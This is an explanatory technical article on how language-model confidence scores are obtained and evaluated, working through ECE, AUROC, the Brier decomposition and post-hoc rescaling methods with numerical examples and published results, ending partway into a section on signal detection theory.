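# Whether adjusting a language model's confidence can separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones

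## Confidence scores and the two ways to judge them

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time. Many people now use these models to answer questions, but some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as fluently as a right one. A confidence score is a number attached to one answer, meant as the probability that the answer is correct. It can warn readers of errors that are hard to notice from the text alone.

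*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence follows its correctness, a user can look for its errors by checking the answers with low scores. The other model's scores don't distinguish its errors from its correct answers, so the user has to check every answer or none. The same difference matters for software agents, programs in which a model acts on its own output, because the program can stop or ask a person when a score is low. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, which concerns one specific answer, from uncertainty, which measures how widely a model's probability spreads over all the answers it might give.

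Developers seldom publish evidence on whether their models' confidence matches their accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found dozens of capability and safety results but no measurement of this.

Developers can adjust a model's confidence scores by rescaling them, changing the prompt, altering the network's internal activity, adding evidence from elsewhere or training the model further. Any of these may bring the scores closer to the model's average rate of correct answers. But that doesn't guarantee that correct answers will score higher than incorrect ones, which is what a user needs to find the errors.

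### Where the scores come from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. The model writes the score next to its answer, in words or digits, such as "medium" or "61%". This is called stated confidence, or verbalized confidence in papers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to do this for arithmetic problems. The method needs only the model's text, so it works even when the user can't access the network itself.

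In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of asking a model for its confidence. They asked simply for an answer and a confidence, or for several guesses with a probability for each. They also gave the model its finished answer in a fresh session and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. In another version, the model rated each step of its solution, and the product of those ratings became the score.

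The confidence scores that language models state tend to cluster at high values. Xiong and colleagues found that most scores from GPT-4 and other models of that time fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Newer models that reason at length before they answer show a similar pattern. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew ten responses per question from three small open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a score below 50%. The scores of wrong answers also clustered at high values.

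The meaning of a confidence score depends on when the model is asked for it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score given before the reasoning can only estimate the chance that the model will solve the question, while a score given afterwards can take the finished answer into account.

Token probability requires no asking. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Let $r_1$ be the probability of the answer's first token given the question, $r_2$ that of the second token given the question and the first token, and so on. The probability of a whole answer of $T$ tokens is the product of these numbers:

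$$P(\text{answer}) = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_T$$

The product of the token probabilities is very small for long answers, so researchers often take its $T$-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the probabilities. Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner score. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the answer position, divide each by their sum, and use the largest as the score.

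Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the model assigns probabilities to wordings, while the user cares about the claim they express. If a model puts 90% of its probability on one answer but splits it evenly among three phrasings, each phrasing has a probability of 30%. For a simple claim, one could add up the probabilities of the paraphrases, but Lin and colleagues point out that a complex claim has far too many of them. High token probabilities can also mislead. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word fits its context but the sentence is false.

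Agreement across samples takes its evidence from repetition. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the score of an answer is the share of samples that match it. For an answer $\tilde{y}$ and $M$ samples $\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_M$, the formula is

$$C = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}]$$

where the term after the sum sign is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Terranova and colleagues use ten samples, so seven matching answers make a score of 0.7, and no score between 0.7 and 0.8 can occur. The cost of computing grows with the number of samples. Someone also has to decide what counts as a match. That is trivial for a letter or a number, but sentences first need sorting by meaning.

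In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question and an answer it had produced earlier, then asked it to choose whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. Their score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the option "true". This is still a token probability, but it is the probability of a verdict on the answer, so it isn't split among different phrasings of the answer. When the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) was typically close to 50%.

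A probe is a small classifier that predicts a quantity, such as likely correctness, from a model's internal activity instead of its output. This activity consists of the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a question. What the probe learns to predict depends on its training labels. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) recorded the activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a probe to predict whether ten sampled answers would differ in meaning more than was typical for that model and task. Their probe therefore estimates how consistent the model's answers will be, which may differ from how correct they will be.

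Kadavath and colleagues used correctness as the label. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained a small added output layer to predict the share that were correct. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". It isn't strictly a probe, because they retrained the whole network along with the new layer. It scores the question before the model has generated a particular answer.

### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

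Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with a score of 70%, 70% are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the score. The condition applies to groups of answers. A single answer with a score of 70% turns out either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows whether 70% was the proper number.

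Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that scores its correct answers at 3% and its incorrect ones at 2% discriminates perfectly.

Both properties depend on the kind of score and the set of questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and ask evaluators to say which signal they are testing.

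The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar scores and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

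Many researchers use ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1, though Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of answers into each bin. The choice of bins can change the ECE considerably. For Ghosh and colleagues' probe, the ECE on the same 842 questions was 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen.

For discrimination the common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name refers to a plot, but one can skip the plot. Pick one correct answer and one incorrect answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

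$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the score of the correct answer and $s^{-}$ that of the incorrect one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes the same quantity as a proportion of pairs, which is the easiest form to calculate by hand. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means that incorrect answers tend to score higher than correct ones. Ties matter especially for stated confidence, because its scores bunch at a few values and so produce many ties.

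The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the question of how to grade a forecast that gives a probability. For confidence scores it is the mean squared difference between the score $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

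Lower Brier scores are better, and giving every answer 50% confidence results in a score of 0.25. Unlike ECE and AUROC, the Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. This makes it a convenient single measure but hard to interpret, since an improvement could come from either.

### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take the two apart. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the derivation in a few lines. Take all the answers that share the score $p_k$. Let $w_k$ be their share of the total, $q_k$ their accuracy, and $b$ the base rate, which is the model's overall share of correct answers. A fraction $q_k$ of the group has the outcome 1 and the rest has the outcome 0, so the mean squared error inside the group is

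$$q_k (1 - p_k)^2 + (1 - q_k) p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k (1 - q_k)$$

The term $(p_k - q_k)^2$ disappears when the score equals the group's accuracy. The term $q_k(1 - q_k)$ stays whatever the score is, because it reflects the mixture of right and wrong answers inside the group. Averaged over all groups, that mixture equals

$$b(1 - b) - \sum_k w_k (q_k - b)^2$$

and putting the pieces together gives Murphy's formula:

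$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

The three parts are

$$\text{reliability} = \sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

$$\text{resolution} = \sum_k w_k (q_k - b)^2$$

$$\text{uncertainty} = b(1 - b)$$

Reliability, despite its name, measures error, so its best value is zero. It resembles ECE but uses squared gaps instead of absolute ones. Resolution is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. It is zero if every group has the same accuracy as the whole set. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so changing the scores without changing the answers doesn't affect it.

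Uncertainty equals the Brier score of a forecast that always gives the base rate, so it serves as a baseline. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) concludes that a useful forecast must have more resolution than reliability error. Otherwise, always giving the base rate would score at least as well.

Unlike AUROC, resolution doesn't depend on whether higher scores go with higher or lower accuracy. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a score that is 0 for everything true and 1 for everything false. This score has the highest possible resolution, because the two groups differ completely in accuracy, but its AUROC is zero.

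Differences in the base rate can make comparisons between models misleading. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that a model with accuracy $a$ that gives every answer the same score $q$ has a Brier score of $q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$. With $q$ at 0.9, a model that is right 55% of the time gets 0.37 and a model that is right 80% of the time gets 0.17. The more accurate model gets a much better (lower) score, even though both models give every answer the same confidence.

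### Twenty answers, worked through

Suppose a model answers 20 questions and states a confidence for each. It uses only three values, all of them high.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 | 6 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 8 | 4 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.55 |

Eleven of the 20 answers are correct, so the base rate is 0.55. The ECE weights each gap by the group's share of the answers:

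$$\text{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.08 + 0.16 + 0.11 = 0.35$$

The average stated confidence is 90%, which is 35 points above the base rate. This gap equals the ECE because the model is overconfident in every group. If the model had been underconfident in one group, the ECE would have been larger than the gap.

For AUROC, pair each of the 11 correct answers with each of the 9 incorrect ones, which makes 99 pairs. The incorrect answers divide into two at 95%, four at 90% and three at 80%. The six correct answers at 95% each beat the seven incorrect ones below them, for 42 wins. The four correct answers at 90% each beat the three at 80%, for 12 more, and the single correct answer at 80% beats nothing. That makes 54 wins. The ties number $6 \times 2 + 4 \times 4 + 1 \times 3 = 31$ and count half:

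$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{54 + 15.5}{99} \approx 0.70$$

So the scores do carry information about which answers are right, although nearly a third of the pairs are ties.

The Brier score adds up squared errors. A correct answer at 95% costs $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and an incorrect one costs $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, so the group at 95% contributes $6 \times 0.0025 + 2 \times 0.9025 = 1.82$. The group at 90% contributes $4 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81 = 3.28$, and the group at 80% contributes $1 \times 0.04 + 3 \times 0.64 = 1.96$. Together:

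$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1.82 + 3.28 + 1.96}{20} = 0.353$$

Murphy's terms locate the damage:

$$\text{reliability} = 0.4 \times 0.20^2 + 0.4 \times 0.40^2 + 0.2 \times 0.55^2 = 0.1405$$

$$\text{resolution} = 0.4 \times (0.75 - 0.55)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.50 - 0.55)^2 + 0.2 \times (0.25 - 0.55)^2 = 0.035$$

$$\text{uncertainty} = 0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$$

As a check, $0.1405 - 0.035 + 0.2475 = 0.353$. The reliability error is about four times the resolution, so by the standard above, this model's stated confidence is worse than a constant.

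### The same score for every answer

If all 20 scores are replaced with 55%, they form one group whose average score and accuracy are both 0.55, so the ECE falls from 0.35 to zero. All 99 pairs become ties, so AUROC falls to $49.5 / 99 = 0.5$. Reliability and resolution are both zero, which leaves a Brier score of 0.2475.

Two of the three measures have improved, but the user can no longer use the scores to decide which answers to check. With the original scores, a user who had time to check four answers would pick the four at 80% and find three errors. When every answer has the same score, the user has to pick four at random and would find 1.8 errors on average. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, note that a constant output equal to the base rate automatically satisfies the definition of calibration.

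A much better score than this constant can have the same ECE. If the three groups had scores of 75%, 50% and 25%, each score would match its group's accuracy and the ECE would again be zero. But the answers would be in their original order, with an AUROC of 0.70, and the Brier score would drop to $0.2475 - 0.035 = 0.2125$. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't show how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

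A confidence score can vary between answers and still be well calibrated but poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence, after calibration, had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than agreement across samples but only half the resolution, because stated confidence clustered near the base rate.

A high AUROC can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose a model gives 95% to all 11 correct answers and 85% to all 9 incorrect ones. Every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, so the AUROC is 1. But anyone who reads 85% as a probability will expect seven or eight of those nine answers to be right, and none is. The ECE is 0.41, and the Brier score is 0.3265, worse than the 0.2475 from giving every answer 55%. A cutoff at 90% would separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones, but a user can find that cutoff only by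 using answers already known to be right or wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues found a less clear-cut case of this with P(IK). After training on trivia questions alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, with a Brier score of 0.194. When the training data also included arithmetic and other tasks, AUROC rose only to 0.987, but the Brier score fell to 0.042. The trivia-trained score already ranked the arithmetic questions well, and much of its error came from having numbers on the wrong scale. On unfamiliar tasks the predictions were mostly too low, so a program that read them as probabilities would have withheld correct answers.

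## Rescaling the scores after the model has answered

Post-hoc calibration changes a model's confidence scores without changing the model. Someone marks a sample of the model's answers as correct or incorrect, uses the marks to fit a rule that turns an old score into a new one, and applies the rule to every later score. This takes very little computation, because the model doesn't have to run again and its answers stay the same.

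The labelled data (answers marked correct or incorrect) used to fit the rescaling rule have to come from questions similar to those the model will face later. A fair test also needs a second set of labelled answers, because a rule tends to look better on the answers used to fit it.

### Four ways to fit the rule

Temperature scaling works on logits, the raw numbers that a network computes for its options before it turns them into probabilities. Guo and colleagues recommended it for neural networks in 2017. It divides every logit $z_i$ by the same positive number $T$, the temperature:

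$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, lowering the highest one, while a temperature below 1 sharpens them. The option with the largest logit still has the highest probability either way, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. To fit $T$, one tries different values on the labelled data and keeps the best, usually the one with the lowest log loss. Log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct option.

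Stated confidence comes without a list of logits, but one can convert a single score $s$ into a logit, $\log \frac{s}{1-s}$, divide it by $T$ and convert the result back. In the example with 20 answers, the stated values of 95%, 90% and 80% have logits of 2.94, 2.20 and 1.39. The log loss is lowest at a temperature of about 6.3, which turns the three values into 61%, 59% and 55%. The answers stated at 80% are right only 25% of the time, but no temperature can lower their score that far, because dividing a positive logit by a positive number leaves it positive and so keeps the score above 50%.

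Platt scaling removes this limit by adding a second number. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic outputs for support vector machines*, fitted a curve of the form

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a x + b)}}$$

to the output $x$ of an older kind of classifier. For confidence scores, $x$ is usually the logit of $s$. The number $a$ stretches or squeezes the scale and $b$ shifts all of it up or down. Both come from minimising the log loss on the labelled data. For the 20 answers the best values are about 1.42 for $a$ and −3.1 for $b$, and the new scores are 75%, 51% and 24%.

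Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. Among all rules that never give a higher old score a lower new one, it finds the one that fits the labels with the smallest squared error. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002) applied it to classifiers in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*. The procedure sorts the labelled answers by score, groups those with equal scores, and uses each group's accuracy as its new score. If a group is less accurate than the one just below it, the procedure merges the two and gives them their joint accuracy. It repeats this until accuracy never falls as the score rises. The three groups in the example are already in order, so their new scores are their accuracies, 75%, 50% and 25%.

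Histogram binning divides the range of scores into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of that bin's labelled answers that were correct. A higher bin can get a lower number than the bin below it. With bins ten points wide, the answers at 95% and 90% fall into the same bin. Ten of those 16 are correct, so all of them get 62.5%, and the four answers at 80% get 25%.

| Rule | 95% becomes | 90% becomes | 80% becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
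|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 80% | 0.35 | 0.353 | 0.70 |
| Temperature scaling | 61% | 59% | 55% | 0.15 | 0.241 | 0.70 |
| Platt scaling | 75% | 51% | 24% | 0.005 | 0.2125 | 0.70 |
| Isotonic regression | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.70 |
| Histogram binning | 62.5% | 62.5% | 25% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.62 |

The ECE, computed here with each distinct score as its own bin, drops under every rule, while the AUROC gets worse with binning and otherwise stays the same. The two ECEs of zero are too optimistic because each rule was fitted and tested on the same 20 answers. The ECE would be higher on new answers, by an amount that depends on how much labelled data there is. If a bin holds 25 labelled answers and its true accuracy is 50%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about ten percentage points. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling fit only one or two numbers,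 so they need less data than the other two rules.

### Why AUROC stays the same

Three of the rules in the table left AUROC at exactly 0.70, and this follows from its definition. A rule $f$ is strictly increasing if a higher score always gets a higher new score. Take any pair of answers, one correct with score $s^{+}$ and one incorrect with score $s^{-}$. Then

$$s^{+} > s^{-} \iff f(s^{+}) > f(s^{-}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad s^{+} = s^{-} \iff f(s^{+}) = f(s^{-})$$

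Each pair is still the same win, tie or loss after the change. AUROC is the average of these results over all pairs, so it can't change. Temperature scaling of a single score is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling if $a$ is positive.

A strictly increasing rule also leaves resolution unchanged. Two answers get the same new score exactly when they had the same old score, so each group in Murphy's formula keeps its members and its accuracy. Any improvement in the Brier score must therefore come from the reliability term, and no strictly increasing rule can lower the Brier score of these 20 answers below 0.2125.

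A user with time to check four answers would still pick the same four, although the new score of 25% is a much better warning than 80%.

### Rescaling in measured scores

The clearest measurements come from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which studied how models decide when to abstain and also used activation steering. The team gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded two confidence scores for every answer. The first was the token probability of the chosen option, which they rescaled with a temperature. For the second, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each representing a range of ten percentage points. They rescaled this stated confidence with isotonic regression. They fitted both rescaling methods on a separate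 set of 1,000 questions.

| Model | Stated confidence: ECE before | ECE after | AUROC | Token probability: ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.546 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.746 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.533 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.631 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.559 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.604 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.703 |

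Isotonic regression cut the ECE of stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to 0.032 or less. (The paper's text gives the lower end of the new range as 0.005, but its table lists 0.001 for GPT-4o.) After rescaling, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability in all four models but was worse at finding errors in each, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75 for token probability.

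The paper's main text also reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o, far above the 0.746 in the table. The 0.90 appears next to the fitted temperature of 4.1, so it seems to come from the separate questions that the team used for fitting. But those questions come from the same source, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The other three models also have a gap, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 next to their fitted temperatures and 0.63 to 0.70 in the table. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The table is the better basis for a comparison because its results for both kinds of confidence come from the same 1,000 answers.

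Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, provide an even starker case. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether such an oracle's confidence indicates when it is right. They used models that they or other researchers had trained to keep one of 20 words secret, and the oracle had to name the word from the internal activity alone. They applied each method of scoring confidence to 6,000 attempts per oracle. The figures below are for the oracle built on Qwen3-8B, with isotonic regression fitted on one half of the attempts and tested on the other.

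| Source of the score | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number written by the oracle | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.007 |
| Token probability | 0.840 | 0.258 | 0.021 |
| Agreement across 20 samples | 0.829 | 0.067 | 0.029 |
| Probability among the 20 candidate words | 0.940 | 0.081 | 0.012 |

The oracle wrote a confidence close to 100% for almost every answer, and the AUROC of this written number was barely above chance. Yet after rescaling it had the lowest ECE of the four. Torrielli and colleagues point out that the rescaling rule is itself fitted to the labels. When a score hardly varies, the rule can replace it with the overall accuracy, and the result is well calibrated for the same reason that a constant is. Temperature scaling helped this score less and left an ECE of 0.241, partly because of the 50% limit, since this oracle named the right word in only 41% of its free-text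 answers.

Low ECE obtained this way depends on the base rate staying the same. Torrielli and colleagues also fitted the rules on ten of the secret words and tested them on the other ten. The ECE of the written number was 0.691 before isotonic regression and still 0.217 after. Because the written number was almost always near 100%, an ECE of 0.691 means that the oracle was right about 31% of the time on the test words, well below its average. The rule was fitted to easier words, so it overestimated accuracy on the harder ones. For agreement across samples, which was already fairly well calibrated, isotonic regression raised the ECE from 0.061 to 0.094.

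Large-scale tests of temperature scaling on ordinary question answering show a similar pattern. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compares a training method called EliCal with two recent variants of temperature scaling, Thermometer and DACA. On about 38,000 questions from five collections, with the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Thermometer had an average ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.59, while DACA had 0.10 and 0.68. Agreement in meaning across 20 samples had a worse ECE, 0.16, but a better AUROC, 0.74. On five further collections, DACA and agreement had similar AUROCs, 0.71 and 0.70, although DACA's ECE was less than half as large.

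Ni and colleagues found that most of the temperatures the two methods chose were between 5 and 10. Temperatures that high lower the confidence on all questions, which brings average confidence closer to average accuracy. That is enough for a low ECE, but it does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### When rescaling does change the order

The proof covers only rules that are strictly increasing, and several common rules aren't. Isotonic regression never reverses two scores, but it can make them equal. Suppose that in the labelled data the 95% group had been right half the time and the 90% group three quarters of the time, the opposite of the example. Isotonic regression would give both groups a score of 62.5%. On the labelled answers, AUROC would rise from 0.54 to 0.62, because pairs in the wrong order would become ties. But if the reversal was due to chance and new answers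 follow the original pattern, the same change would lower AUROC from 0.70 to 0.62.

Histogram binning is riskier because it does not have to preserve the order of the scores. With narrower bins, it would swap the two groups, which would raise AUROC to 0.70 on the labelled answers but lower it to 0.54 on new answers that follow the original pattern.

Platt scaling reverses the order of the scores if the fitted $a$ is negative, which can help. For the oracle built on Qwen3.6-27B, Torrielli and colleagues found that the written confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones, with an AUROC of 0.404. Reversing the order would raise the AUROC to 0.596. The labelled data add one piece of information here, which is whether higher scores indicate right or wrong answers.

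The least obvious exception is temperature scaling, which can change AUROC when questions have three or more options. It leaves AUROC unchanged when applied to a single score, or to questions with two options, where the top probability depends only on the gap between two logits. But papers often state that it never affects AUROC. Kumaran and colleagues do, and so their table omits the AUROC of the unscaled token probabilities.

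A model might answer two questions with four options each. Its logits are 4, 2, 2 and 2 on question A, and 4, 3.2, −10 and −10 on question B.

| Temperature | Top probability, question A | Top probability, question B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

At temperature 1 the model is slightly more confident in its answer to question A than in its answer to question B, but at temperature 4 it is much more confident in its answer to B. It picks the same option on each question at both temperatures. If its answer to A is correct and its answer to B is wrong, raising the temperature lowers AUROC, because the wrong answer now has the higher confidence.

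This happens because temperature changes how much each of the other options affects the top probability. At a very low temperature, the top probability depends mostly on the gap between the best option and the runner-up, which is 2 for question A and 0.8 for question B. At a very high temperature, it depends on the gap between the best option and the average of all four, which is 1.5 for A and 7.2 for B. Question B has one option close to the best and two that the model has all but excluded. Raising the temperature increases the probabilities of A's three weaker options much more than those of B's two nearly excluded ones.

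Rescaling seems to have reordered some of the scores in Kumaran and colleagues' study. The rank correlation between stated confidence and token probability depends only on the order of the scores, so it would have stayed the same if rescaling had preserved that order. They report that across the four models it ranged from 0.17 to 0.47 before rescaling and from 0.23 to 0.51 after. The paper gives only one AUROC value per model, so it is unclear how much the reordering changed AUROC.

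Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley measured AUROC before and after rescaling in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). In their task, a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 had to choose it from 24 similar ones. Over 554 choices, the model was right 53% of the time, but its average token probability was 97%. Rescaling with a temperature of 16.5 cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157, while AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.623.

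Temperature alone didn't cause that drop. OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for only the 20 likeliest tokens, so some of the 24 pieces were often missing, and the researchers gave those a fixed low score before rescaling. In a footnote, they attribute the change in order to this step, because the number of missing pieces varied from turn to turn. The drop is small, and they don't test whether it could be due to chance. Still, in this measurement, a procedure called temperature scaling made the ranking worse.

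In the same experiment, rescaling the token probabilities improved their Brier score from 0.439 to 0.271. This was still worse than the 0.249 they would have scored if every choice had been given a confidence of 53%, the base rate. Poelitz and colleagues note that the rescaled scores of right and wrong choices were nearly indistinguishable.

### A separate rule for each subject

A rule that uses only the score can't separate two answers with the same score, but a rule that also uses the subject of the question can if the subjects differ. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives each answer a confidence of 80%. It gets 45 of the 50 history questions right, but only 25 of the 50 medicine questions.

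With one rule for everything, all 100 scores become 70%, the overall accuracy, which gives an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. With one rule per subject, the history answers get 90% and the medicine answers 50%. There are 70 correct and 30 incorrect answers, which makes 2,100 pairs. A correct history answer beats an incorrect medicine answer in $45 \times 25 = 1{,}125$ of them. Pairs from the same subject are ties, and there are $45 \times 5 + 25 \times 25 = 850$. So

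$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1125 + 425}{2100} \approx 0.74$$

The ECE is zero in both cases, but the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17.

All of this gain comes from the subject label, because the model's own confidence was the same for every question. Within each subject, the scores are still identical, so AUROC is still 0.5. A doctor who asks this model only about medicine gets 50 answers, all with a confidence of 50%, so the scores don't help the doctor choose which ones to check.

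Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, gave a name to the error that a single rule leaves behind: grouping loss. Let $s$ be the score of an answer and $c$ the outcome, 1 or 0. Let $g$ be the accuracy of all answers with that score, and let $q$ be the probability that this answer is correct given everything one could know about the question and the answer. The expected squared error then has three parts:

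$$E[(s - c)^2] = E[(s - g)^2] + E[(g - q)^2] + E[(q - c)^2]$$

The first part is the calibration error, which a well-fitted rule can remove. The second part, grouping loss, is large when answers with the same score have very different chances of being correct. The last part is chance that no available information could remove. In the example, $g$ is 0.7 for every answer. If the subject were the only information available, $q$ would be 0.9 for history and 0.5 for medicine, which gives a grouping loss of $0.2^2 = 0.04$, the same amount by which the Brier score fell. Real history questions also differ in how likely the model is to answer them correctly, so the true grouping loss would be higher.

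Grouping loss is harder to measure than ECE because $q$ can't be observed for a single answer. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2023) gives a lower bound on the loss by dividing inputs with similar scores into regions and comparing the accuracy of those regions. If the accuracy differs, the score has grouped together cases that could have been told apart.

*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of the same name out of concern that a predictor could be well calibrated for a population as a whole but badly wrong about some of the groups in it. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a small tolerance, inside every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap. In the example, a score of 70% for everything is calibrated but not multicalibrated, because it is 20 points too low for history and 20 points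 too high for medicine.

The algorithm looks for a group and a score level where the average score differs from the share of correct answers by more than the tolerance. It shifts the scores of those answers by the difference and then searches again. Starting from 70% everywhere, it would raise the scores of the history answers to 90%, lowering the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19, and then lower those of the medicine answers to 50%, bringing the Brier score to 0.17. When groups overlap, correcting one can create a new gap in another, so the search may return to the same answers several times. It has to end eventually, because correcting a gap of size $d$ in a share $w$ of the answers reduces the squared error by $w d^2$, and the error can't go below zero.

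Rescaling scores separately for each group of questions requires labelled data for every group. Ten subjects with ten score levels each make 100 combinations, and each combination needs enough labelled answers to estimate its accuracy reliably. A program must also be able to tell which group a question belongs to when it arrives. It could do this for a subject such as medicine, but not for "questions the model tends to get wrong" unless something other than the score can identify them.

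## Pushing confidence up or down with prompts and internal steering

Developers can also change a model's confidence before it produces a score, by prompting it to be more cautious or by altering its internal activity while it runs. Unlike an order-preserving rescaling, either method could change which answers score higher. But either may also make the model more doubtful about everything, so that it flags more of its correct answers along with more of its errors.

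### Telling caution from recognition

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Researchers developed it in the 1950s to study observers such as radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise.

Suppose a model flags the answers it doubts, either by abstaining or by giving them a low score. Flagging a wrong answer is a hit, and flagging a correct answer is a false alarm. Let $H$ be the share of wrong answers that the model flags and $F$ the share of correct answers that it flags. The theory describes the model with two numbers, the sensitivity $d'$ ("d prime") and the criterion $c$:

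$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.69)$ is about 0.5 and $z(0.31)$ is about −0.5.

The theory assumes the model has some amount of doubt about each answer and flags the answer if that doubt exceeds a threshold. Doubt follows one bell curve for correct answers and another of the same width for wrong answers. Sensitivity is the distance between the centers of the two curves. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold, measured from the point midway between those centers, so a model with a high $c$ flags few answers.

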